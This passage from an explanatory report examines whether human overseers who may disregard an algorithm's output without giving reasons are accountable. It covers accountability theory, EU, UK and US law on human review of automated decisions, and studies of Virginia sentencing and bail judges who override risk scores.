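# Accountability of human overseers who can ignore an algorithm without giving reasons

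## What makes a human overseer accountable?

Public bodies and companies use software to inform many decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a benefit, a visa, a job interview or release before trial. The organisation that uses such a system is its deployer, as distinct from the provider that built it. Deployers commonly leave the final decision to a member of staff, who may disregard the software's output. Often that person doesn't have to give reasons, whether they follow the output or not. Whether anyone is accountable for the decision depends a good deal on what "accountable" means, and lawyers, philosophers and scholars of public administration have used the word in several ways.

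Suppose a benefits officer is reviewing a request for an advance payment, and his screen shows a score of "high risk of fraud" next to the claimant's name. He looks through the file and pays the money without writing down anything about the score.

The claimant has her money and little reason to ask questions. If a later request fails, she may wonder whether the office had some mark against her all along, but the most she is likely to learn is that an official approved the earlier payment. The officer's manager can find out more. If the payment turns out to have gone to a fraudster, the manager can get the score and the time of payment from the logs, but not whether the officer doubted the score, missed it, or had a document that explained it. The manager can ask him, but after several hundred other files he will probably reconstruct his reason in good faith rather than remember it. A court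 might examine the decision if a different officer refused another claimant with the same score and that claimant brought a case. The judge can order the department to produce its logs, hear both officers as witnesses and decide whether each decision was lawful on the file, but may be unable to establish the first officer's reason if he no longer remembers it.

A similar case exists at the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs a machine-learning model on requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. DWP provided 1.4 million such advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. According to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the model estimates the probability of fraud, and high-risk requests go to an employee who decides whether to pay. The department mixes in requests from a control group, shows the employee no risk rating and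 does not reveal that the model made the referral. Claimants can appeal in the ordinary way, but there is no separate process for the model. Because the employee never sees the score, they can neither ignore it nor defer to it. This protects against automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking the evidence, but it also means that the employee cannot tell a claimant why her request was referred when others were not.

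### The vocabulary

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve, or can change, an algorithm's output before it takes effect. The person who holds that power in a particular case is the overseer. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". They chose this definition because regulators think in those terms, but they criticise it for hiding the many other points at which people shape such systems.

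A prediction, such as "high risk of fraud", estimates what will happen, while a recommendation, such as "refuse payment", is advice on what to do about it. An override is a decision that departs from the output, whether the overseer reverses the output or disregards it. The override rate is the share of recommendations from which overseers depart. When the output is only a prediction, it is unclear what counts as departing from it. An officer might accept that the risk of fraud is high and pay anyway, because the sum is small and the claimant has no food in the house. His payment is an override only if the office has a rule or habit of refusing claims with high scores, and even then the payment does not show whether he rejected the prediction or thought something else mattered more.

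Discretion is the authority to choose among several lawful decisions in a case. Whether an official must explain that choice is a separate question, and many officials have both wide discretion and a duty to give reasons.

The overseer's share in the decision also varies. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by what the person can contribute to the computation. In its route-planner example, a driver who can only accept or reject a single route is doing "trivial monitoring", one who picks from several finished routes takes an "endpoint action", and one who works out the journey back and forth with the machine is in an "involved interaction". The benefits officer's decision is an endpoint action because he decides after the software has produced its score. If the software were going to refuse the money by itself and he could only stop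 it, he would be a monitor, with much less of the decision to account for. Chiodo and colleagues see an unavoidable trade-off, since more exchanges between person and machine make the process easier to explain but responsibility harder to assign.

### Accountability as a relation

Most writers on algorithms borrow their definition of accountability from work on the European Union's institutions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition that an observer could check. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

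If the manager is the forum, the benefits officer meets most of the conditions for accountability. He answers to the manager as an employee, and the manager can question him, judge his conduct and impose consequences ranging from retraining to dismissal. But no rule requires him to explain how he treated the score, and he has left no explanation. This weakens the other conditions, because nothing prompts the manager to ask until a payment goes wrong, and by then the manager can judge only the result. An officer who paid a fraudster after careful checks therefore gets a warning, while a colleague who paid an honest claimant without opening the file is not questioned.

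Courts are a stronger forum because they apply detailed legal standards, but the actor before them is often someone other than the overseer. Bovens describes how forums deal with "many hands", the difficulty of working out which of many officials contributed what. One way is to treat the organisation as the actor. The department then answers for the payment, and the officer may never have to.

The claimant is in the weakest position. Bovens lists clients among the possible forums but doubts that they usually count as full forums, because they often have no means of judging and sanctioning. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) addresses this by expanding his two-party model to include the developers or operators of a system, the regulators who can demand changes, and the public, who often press their claims through the courts.

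People have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens thinks it should, because if nothing could follow from a bad answer, the official would merely be volunteering information. The consequences need only be possible, and he avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress. Openness alone does not meet the definition. The department could publish every log it holds without any particular body having to read them or ask a question. *Accountability Capture* (2025) follows Bovens in holding that records matter in so far as they help someone give an account to a forum, as one line from the officer about the score would have done.

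### What accountability is not

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used "responsible" in several senses in a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. His drinking made him responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always blamed the winter storms. The courts held him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. The captain was responsible in all these senses, but when people use office software, someone can easily be responsible in one sense and not in another, and the same is true of accountability.

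Control is power over what happens. A technician who can switch off the fraud model has control over it, even on a day when it works properly and she leaves it running. She has caused no harm, deserves no blame, faces no claim, and is not expected to explain why she left it on. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Orders and financial incentives also steer officials, but they do not require anyone to explain anything.

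Causal responsibility means only having brought something about. A storm can be causally responsible for corrupting a score by cutting a data link, but it could not have any of the other kinds of responsibility.

Legal liability is exposure to a court's order or penalty. A company that merges with a software contractor can, through the merger, owe compensation for an error the contractor made years earlier. The company must pay even though it did not cause the error, could not have prevented it, did nothing blameworthy and has no conduct of its own to explain. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, makes the general point that a person can bear vicarious responsibility for something they did nothing to cause.

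Cases of moral responsibility without liability or accountability are harder to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most analyses share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) also makes causation a necessary condition for moral responsibility for an outcome. But a person can still be blamed for a failed attempt. An officer who rejects a request out of spite, unaware that the money has already gone out, deserves blame for trying to block it, even though he could not have changed the outcome. If the claimant lost nothing, she has no claim for damages, and if no rule requires the officer to explain rejections, he does not have to account for this one.

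Finally, a person can be accountable for a decision without having caused it, being to blame for it or owing damages for it. A new minister, for example, may have to explain to parliament a batch of wrongful refusals made before she was appointed, and may lose her post if her answer is poor, even though she could not have prevented them.

The benefits officer controlled the payment and caused it, but he has given no account of it. Whether he deserves blame is open. The fact that a person always decides, which DWP calls "the ultimate safeguard", therefore does little to settle whether that person is accountable. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) uses Bovens to argue against the idea that accountability is something left with the human once a machine has taken over the rest of the work. Crootof and colleagues say that even to be held responsible, an overseer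 needs the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

Asking for an account is also less hostile than it may sound. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates answerability, an obligation to justify and explain, from blameworthiness, and puts answerability first. The officer might justify the payment by saying that the claimant showed him a lease that explained the odd address, or excuse it by saying that the score loaded after he had pressed the button. Blame becomes an issue only if he can do neither.

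### Agreement needs explaining too

In the example so far, the officer has ignored the score without giving reasons. He could also have followed it and refused the money without giving reasons. The table shows both choices, with and without reasons, for an office where a high score normally leads to refusal.

| | Reasons given | No reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| **Output followed** (payment refused) | "Her bank statements do not match the income she declared." The manager can check the statements. | He may have checked the evidence and agreed, trusted the score, or never opened the file. |
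| **Output overridden** (payment made) | "She moved last month and I have seen the new lease." The manager can check the lease. | He may have had good evidence, missed the score, or done a friend a favour. |

When overseers record no reasons, the log does not show whether they decided carefully. This is true both when they follow the algorithm and refuse a payment and when they override it and pay. An unexplained refusal may reflect considered judgement or rubber-stamping, the routine approval of outputs without independent judgement. It looks safer than an unexplained payment only to someone who already trusts the algorithm's score. In one respect it is worse, because a manager may notice an override and investigate it, whereas agreement makes the system appear to be working well.

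Owen Stevens reports in *Risky business* that, in a parliamentary debate in January 2022, the MP Kate Osamor described 29 constituents whose Universal Credit payments had been stopped indefinitely, for up to 11 months. They had been told little more than that fraud was suspected. A claimant could not have worked out from this whether software had flagged her, whether an official had then checked anything, or what she would need to disprove.

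Silent agreement can also distort what a deployer believes about its own software. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025), a referral counts as correct when the employee then refuses payment. If employees saw the model's ratings and deferred to them, their deference would make the model seem accurate. Hiding the ratings largely removes this circularity, which makes the department's headline figure more reliable. That figure, that the model is about three times better at finding fraud risk than random selection, still measures how often staff agree with the model, and it reflects accuracy only to the extent that staff are right about fraud.

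Some guidance covers an overseer's overrides of an algorithm more fully than their agreements with it. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, asks institutions to record and analyse every override. The checklist has no equivalent item for agreements, though the EDPS does want all decisions to be traceable to their grounds and a sample of logs that covers different kinds of outcome. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), accountability means reviewing both agreements and disagreements.

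A stated reason may not explain the decision, either. Crootof and colleagues warn that an overseer who does not understand the basis of a recommendation can offer little more than a rationalisation after the fact, and that a human presence may make a decision seem more legitimate whether or not the justification is accurate. Still, a manager can check a stated reason against the file, even if it is false, but cannot do so when the overseer gives no reason.

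### A power, a duty to consider and a duty to justify

Rules about overseers tend not to distinguish between three things that can exist separately. One is the power to override an algorithm's output. If the rules give an officer only this power, the officer breaks no rule by never using it. The power may also be weaker in practice than on paper. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Polish system that, between 2014 and 2019, sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

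A duty to consider overriding is more demanding. The overseer must actually consider whether each case calls for a departure from the algorithm, so an officer who refuses forty requests in a row without opening a file is in breach even if every refusal was correct. Compliance is hard to prove, however. Jurors in many common-law trials have a similar duty to weigh the evidence, but they give no reasons for their verdict, so outsiders mostly have to trust that they did it. Jurors must at least persuade each other, a check that is missing when a benefits officer decides alone.

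A duty to justify, or duty to give reasons, obliges the overseer to state why he decided as he did, at the time or on request. The benefits officer lacked this part of Bovens's relation. The duty can apply to every decision, or it can be a one-sided duty, which applies only when the overseer overrides the output or only when he follows it. A person can also have the duty without the power to override the output. For example, a call-centre worker may have to explain to a caller a refusal she cannot change. The EU's AI Act provides for overseers of high-risk systems to have the power to disregard an output, but whether either duty comes with that power depends on other rules.

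## What does the law ask of someone who sets an output aside?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places most of its demands on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing, asylum and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. If the benefits officer worked in Spain, the list would almost certainly cover the software that scores his claimants. The Act's articles on human oversight and on deployers, its logging rules and its right to an explanation all bear on what he must do when he ignores a score, but none of them requires him to record or justify the override.

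### The power to disregard

Article 14 obliges providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and stop the system. Under paragraph 4(d) they must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". All these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

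The provider must supply a system that makes these things possible. Clear documentation and a button that rejects the score could be enough, even if no officer ever presses the button. Similarly, the paragraph on automation bias requires that the officer be able to notice when he is relying on the score, but he breaks no rule in Article 14 by relying on it. He can override the score, but he has no duty to consider doing so or to justify what he does.

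Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum work. The requirement applies only to acting on a match, so an operator who thinks a match is wrong can discard it alone without telling anyone why.

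Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. A job centre whose managers forbid advisers to change the software's categories, as some Polish managers did, would not meet the requirement on authority. Deployers are otherwise free to organise oversight as they like.

An officer could still have to give reasons if the system's instructions for use require it. Providers can specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and deployers must follow the instructions. If the instructions require staff to write down why they reject a score, the office has to arrange for them to do it. But the Act doesn't oblige providers to include such a requirement, and a provider that sells to busy offices has little reason to add one.

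The penalties follow the same pattern. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine an EU institution up to €750,000 for breaking these rules. The official who used the system faces no fine and is accountable only to their employer, if to anyone.

### What the logs must contain

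High-risk systems must record events automatically. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works once it is on the market. These purposes all concern the software. The log may show an override if the officer clicks "reject" inside the program, but if he reads the score on one screen and pays the claimant on another, it may show only that the system produced a score.

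The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must show when each session began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. An investigator would know from these entries whom to question, but not the reasons for that person's decision.

Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. Other laws can change this period. If a claimant's appeal takes a year, the logs could be deleted before it ends unless someone at the office preserves them.

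Spain's AI supervision agency goes further in a guide to human oversight, which recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the action the person finally took (AESIA, 2025). An auditor could then calculate the override rate and review every case where the two differ. The guide also proposes a test mode that shows staff deliberately wrong outputs to see whether they notice. This would give a manager some evidence of whether overseers think about their cases, which ordinary logs can't provide. But the guide isn't binding, and its passage on recording the two actions doesn't include recording the reason for the person's action.

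### What Article 86 gives the person affected

The European Commission's *Article 86* comes closest to a duty to account to the claimant. It lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the deployer must have taken it "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system.

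Those last words matter when an overseer ignores the output. Suppose the score is high and the officer refuses the payment. The refusal appears to rest on the score, so the claimant can ask for an explanation. The office, not the officer, owes her that explanation. Someone in a legal department might write it from the logs without finding out whether the officer opened the file.

Now suppose the score is low, and the officer refuses her anyway because he dislikes her address. The override has harmed her, and she would want to know that the software had found nothing wrong. But the office can reply that it did not decide on the basis of the output, since the officer rejected it. She could argue that the score was part of the basis because he read and weighed it, even though he decided against it. That reading serves the purpose of the article better, but it stretches the wording somewhat.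 Only the office knows whether he ignored the score, so she cannot easily check what it tells her.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system is used to make or help make decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. This notice is due whether or not the overseer follows the output, but it does not include the output itself.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published the more doubtful view that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because data protection law contains an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right.

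### When the rules apply

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, days before the original deadline of 2 August. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general application date did not change, so the Act's obligations take effect at different times.

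| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, for Annex III uses such as benefits and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Article 86 has therefore applied for four months, while the oversight rules are a year away. Its value until then is doubtful because it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk has also been postponed. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027.

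The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private employer with an unchanged hiring tool has no deadline.

### When a human's presence changes the rules

Some laws impose strict duties on automated decisions and much lighter ones, or none, on decisions in which a person takes part. A deployer can then avoid the strict duties by adding an overseer.

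Under the AI Act, adding human oversight to a high-risk system generally does not make it low-risk, because the Act already requires high-risk systems to have oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, treat a system's intended purpose as the only thing that determines whether it falls under Annex III.

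A provider can claim an exemption if the system does only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment. The amount of human involvement may help show that the job is limited. In the Commission's example, software that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines could qualify as preparatory. Software that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case could not, and no system that profiles individuals can use the exemption. The officer's fraud score is ineligible because it both evaluates the case and profiles an individual. A weakness of the exemption is that providers assess their own systems, at least initially.

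Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where it relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of these decisions.

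All of that depends on the word "solely". Once an official takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and the person loses its protections even if the official refused what the software would have granted. To prevent abuse, European data protection authorities said in guidelines from 2018 that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

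The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-reference agency, supplied unfavourable information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision about her.

The Court disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could be left unable to get the information, because the agency that held it would have no duty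 to supply it and the bank generally wouldn't have it.

*SCHUFA* makes it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a bank clerk sign the refusal, because the Court considered what lenders do with a score as well as who signs. But the Court did not say how often a lender can depart from a score and still be drawing strongly on it. Its argument about a gap in legal protection also concerned two separate companies, and is weaker when one department both calculates the score and makes the decision. The judgment offers little to an applicant whom a clerk refused despite a good score, because the score did not produce the refusal.

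An applicant who wants to rely on the judgment also needs to know how closely the bank follows its scores, and only the bank can tell her. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate their compliance, which gives the bank a motive to keep figures on overrides. Those figures would be enough for that purpose even if the clerk gave no reasons. Where the right to information applies, it concerns the automated part of the process rather than a clerk's private doubts about an applicant. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in using someone's data to reach a result such as a credit score.

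### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but in February 2026 it replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles let organisations make significant decisions by automated means more freely, with tighter limits where the decision involves sensitive data such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about these automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

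Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations that declare particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not. The new wording is better than "solely" in one respect, because clicking "approve" all day plainly doesn't count as meaningful involvement. But the threshold is the same, and it applies to each particular decision. A claimant whose officer rubber-stamped the score can make representations and contest the refusal, but one whose officer read her file and overrode the score to her disadvantage has no such right under these articles, because the officer was meaningfully involved in the decision.

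There is some logic to that, because the articles protect people from decisions made by machines, and a person refused the second claimant. But neither claimant can tell from the refusal letter which situation she is in. An officer's note of his reasons would be about the best evidence of meaningful involvement an organisation could have, but nothing in Articles 22A to 22D expressly requires him to write one.

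Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the question in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's finding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. The committee also called for an AI bill, prior approval of high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body. These recommendations to the government have not yet changed anyone's duties.

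Crick, a government chief scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, points out that the agency of the person affected by a decision matters as well as the reviewer's. That person needs to know that AI was involved, understand enough to challenge it, and have an effective way to pursue the challenge. An overseer could fully meet the committee's standard by being informed, independent and right, yet still give that person no information on which to base a challenge.

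### "A principal basis"

A clearer example of a threshold is Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. A system is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must assess the system's effects on privacy and civil rights, train the staff who use it, give affected individuals a chance to appeal and let the public comment, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

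The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs immigration enforcement and the border agencies, has declared that several AI tools presumed to be high-impact are not. It argues that staff review the outputs and do not rely on them fully when making decisions. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) traces this argument through the department's public inventory of AI systems.

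One of these tools is a surveillance tower made by the defence company Anduril. It scans the border, estimates whether a moving object is a person and alerts agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item". Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

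DHS has a point, because an agent who drives out to an alert can see for himself whether he has found a migrant or a cow. Patrols also go where a tripwire is triggered, and few people would say that the tripwire made the arrest. But the agent never reviews what the tower did not flag, and by the time he corrects a false alert, someone may already have met an armed patrol.

The memorandum's wording is enough to make the case against DHS, which doesn't need Froude's broader psychological claim that people cannot review an output without being influenced by it. A decision can have more than one principal basis, and an output can be one of them even if agents don't rely on it fully. By testing for full reliance, DHS has applied a much easier standard than the one in the text. People the towers detect lose the appeal and impact assessment that the safeguards would otherwise provide, and instead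 get only an agent's brief look at a screen.

### Does general public law fill the gap?

Public bodies' duties to explain their decisions are older than software and apply whatever tools the official used. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. If an official at an EU agency ignores a score and turns down an application, the agency must still explain the refusal well enough for the applicant to understand it and for a court to review it.

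Article 41 binds the EU's own institutions. The Court of Justice has held that it is not addressed to member states, although they must respect a similar general principle when they implement EU law. The article also concerns reasons for the decision, not reasons for departing from the software's output. "Your income exceeds the limit" may adequately explain a refusal without telling the applicant that a system had assessed her as eligible and an official had disagreed.

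English common law has no general duty to give reasons. Judges impose one where fairness demands it, and Parliament has added duties in particular statutes, so the duty varies between schemes. Some of the leading cases concern people who set advice aside. In *Doody* (1993), life-sentence prisoners challenged how the Home Secretary fixed the minimum period they would serve. Judges had recommended a period in each case, but the Home Secretary was free to choose another. The House of Lords held that he had to tell a prisoner his reasons for departing from the judges' recommendation.

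In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the Supreme Court held that environmental regulations required councillors to give reasons for granting planning permission against some of their officers' advice. The Court accepted that the common law could also require reasons, for instance when councillors reject professional advice on a controversial scheme that departs from important policies. When councillors follow the advice, a reader can usually find their reasons in the officers' report.

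A claimant's lawyer could use both cases to argue that an official who overrides an algorithm must give reasons. Some bail statutes already require judges to do so, and Home Office caseworkers must give reasons when they reject an immigration tool's recommendations. The analogy is imperfect because a planning report contains pages of reasoning that councillors can adopt, whereas "high risk of fraud" contains none. If councillors may agree in silence because the report provides their reasons, that justification does not cover an official who silently agrees with a bare score. The planning cases therefore support a duty to explain agreement with an algorithm at least as strongly as a duty to explain an override.

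English judges have also allowed some decisions to stand without reasons. In a 1993 case about the Institute of Dental Surgery, the High Court held that a funding body did not have to explain the low research rating it had given the institute, largely because the rating was a matter of academic judgement. An experienced officer who says that something about a file felt wrong might hope for similar treatment, but would probably be less likely to get it if a family's income depended on the decision.

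Other doctrines come closer to a duty to consider. Under *British Oxygen* (1970), a public body may adopt a policy for handling cases but must stay willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An office would break that rule if it refused every claimant with a high score, regardless of what they presented. *Tameside* (1976) adds a duty to inquire. In that case, the education secretary lost after ordering a newly elected council to go ahead with a school reorganisation. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

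Under *Tameside*, the benefits officer may have to make inquiries whether he follows the score or ignores it. If he refuses a payment because of the score, he may have to find out what it is based on or check the claimant's documents. If he ignores the score, he may have to look into whatever prompted it, if the sum is large and the warning specific. But courts leave the extent of the inquiry mostly to the public body and intervene only when no reasonable body could have been satisfied with it. The duty improves the officer's decision but doesn't produce an account of it, because he can make thorough inquiries without writing anything down.

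The Court of Appeal showed in *Bridges* (2020) that a human check does not always release a public body from its obligations. South Wales Police used live facial recognition, and officers reviewed each match before anyone acted on it. Under its statutory duty to consider equality, the force still had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the officers' review as a substitute. The duty covers all the force's functions, automated or not, so having a person review a decision does not take it outside the duty.

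These doctrines have a practical weakness because someone has to go to court to enforce them, usually within three months of the decision. Once a judicial review is under way, the public body must give the judge a full and honest explanation, and the officer may have to give a statement. But judges are wary of reasons that first appear after a claim has begun. Someone who doesn't know that an official overrode a favourable score is also unlikely to bring a claim.

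Most of these rules do not apply to private deployers. Article 41 does not bind companies, and English courts review private bodies only when they perform public functions. Data protection law and the AI Act do cover private firms, with the thresholds and delays already described. A few industries also have their own rules. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons, and bank supervisors look at how lenders override their credit models. An employer in England who overrides a hiring tool's favourable score and rejects a candidate normally does not have to tell her why. If she suspects discrimination, she can go to an employment tribunal, where she must first prove facts from which the tribunal could infer it. The employer must then show that it rejected her for another reason.

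## What do overseers do when they are free to follow or ignore the algorithm?

Few of the rules that let overseers ignore an algorithm require them to explain what they did with its score, so researchers have mostly had to infer this from court and agency records. In those records, American judges depart from algorithms very often, while officials in some European systems almost never do.

### Sentencing in Virginia

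Since 2002, judges in Virginia have been free to follow or ignore an algorithm when sentencing some offenders. The state abolished parole in 1994 and told its sentencing commission to find the lowest-risk quarter of the drug and property offenders who were heading for prison, so that its prisons would not overflow. The commission produced a short worksheet that adds up points for age, sex, earlier convictions, earlier imprisonment and a few other facts. If the total is below a cut-off, the worksheet recommends an alternative to the prison or jail term in the sentencing guidelines. When the commission checked the tool in 2012, it found that 12% of the lower-risk drug offenders were convicted of another felony within three years of release, compared with 44% of the higher-risk ones.

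In fiscal year 2016, 3,396 offenders scored as low risk and were recommended for an alternative sentence. Judges followed the recommendation for 1,433 of them (42%). They also gave alternative sentences to 23% of the offenders for whom the worksheet did not recommend one. Almost half of those who received an alternative sentence still spent time in a local jail, but for a year at most, whereas the median prison sentence for such offences was thirty months.

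One judge gave alternatives to 7% of their low-risk offenders, and another to 85%. There were only about twenty such offenders per judge, so chance explains some of the extremes. But the rate still ranged from 22% to 67% across the state's 31 judicial circuits, which averaged over a hundred low-risk offenders each.

A judge who declined to follow the recommendation did not have to say why. Virginia asks judges for reasons when they depart from the sentencing guidelines, but it does not treat declining the worksheet's recommendation as a departure. (Kentucky's bail reform, by contrast, made judges write down a reason for setting cash bail.)

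An anonymous survey answered by 85 of the state's 161 circuit judges gives some idea of the missing reasons. About half said they always or almost always considered the worksheet, and another third usually did. One judge wrote that he or she paid it very little attention and did not go to psychics either. But seven in ten rated the treatment programmes and other alternatives in their area as less than adequate, and three quarters said that having more of these options would change how they sentenced. The sentencing data support this, since judges gave more alternative sentences in districts with more treatment available.

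A judge can therefore agree that an offender is low risk and still send him to prison because the local mental health service has a thirteen-week wait. Another judge might think the crime deserves prison whatever the risk, which is a legitimate view in sentencing. In the data, both look the same as the judge who dismissed the worksheet as fortune-telling. A one-line written reason in each case would have shown the difference. Six in ten of the judges thought that requiring written reasons would lead to more alternative sentences, but two thirds opposed the requirement, and some complained about the extra paperwork.

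### Testing bail judges against the algorithm

It is hard to say whether a Virginia judge's override was a mistake, because a sentence can have several aims. Overrides are easier to assess in bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where the law lets bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. They call either event misconduct.

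The judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

Judging the quality of these overrides takes some work. A strict judge who detains many people will see less misconduct than a lenient one even if she is no better at spotting risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, they ask what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The measure for judge *j* is

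Δ*ⱼ* = *Mⱼ* − *Mₛ₍ⱼ₎*

where *Mⱼ* is the rate of misconduct among the people she released and *Mₛ₍ⱼ₎* is the rate among those the algorithm would have released. A positive number means that her discretion made decisions less accurate. A judge who ranks defendants just as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more or fewer of them, scores zero.

*Mₛ₍ⱼ₎* includes people whom the judge detained. They could not miss a court date while in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Using the records of released defendants to estimate this would be misleading, because judges presumably had some reason for detaining the others.

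The city's rota provides a way round this. Defendants go to whichever judge is on shift, so among people arrested at the same time the assignment is close to random, and every judge sees a similar mix. If a judge releases nearly all the defendants at or below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among those released is close to the rate for the whole group. Where no judge is that lenient, the researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing. Repeating the estimate at different risk scores shows how the algorithm would have done at every release rate in the data.

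By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, but this estimate deserves less weight because its standard error is 14 points.

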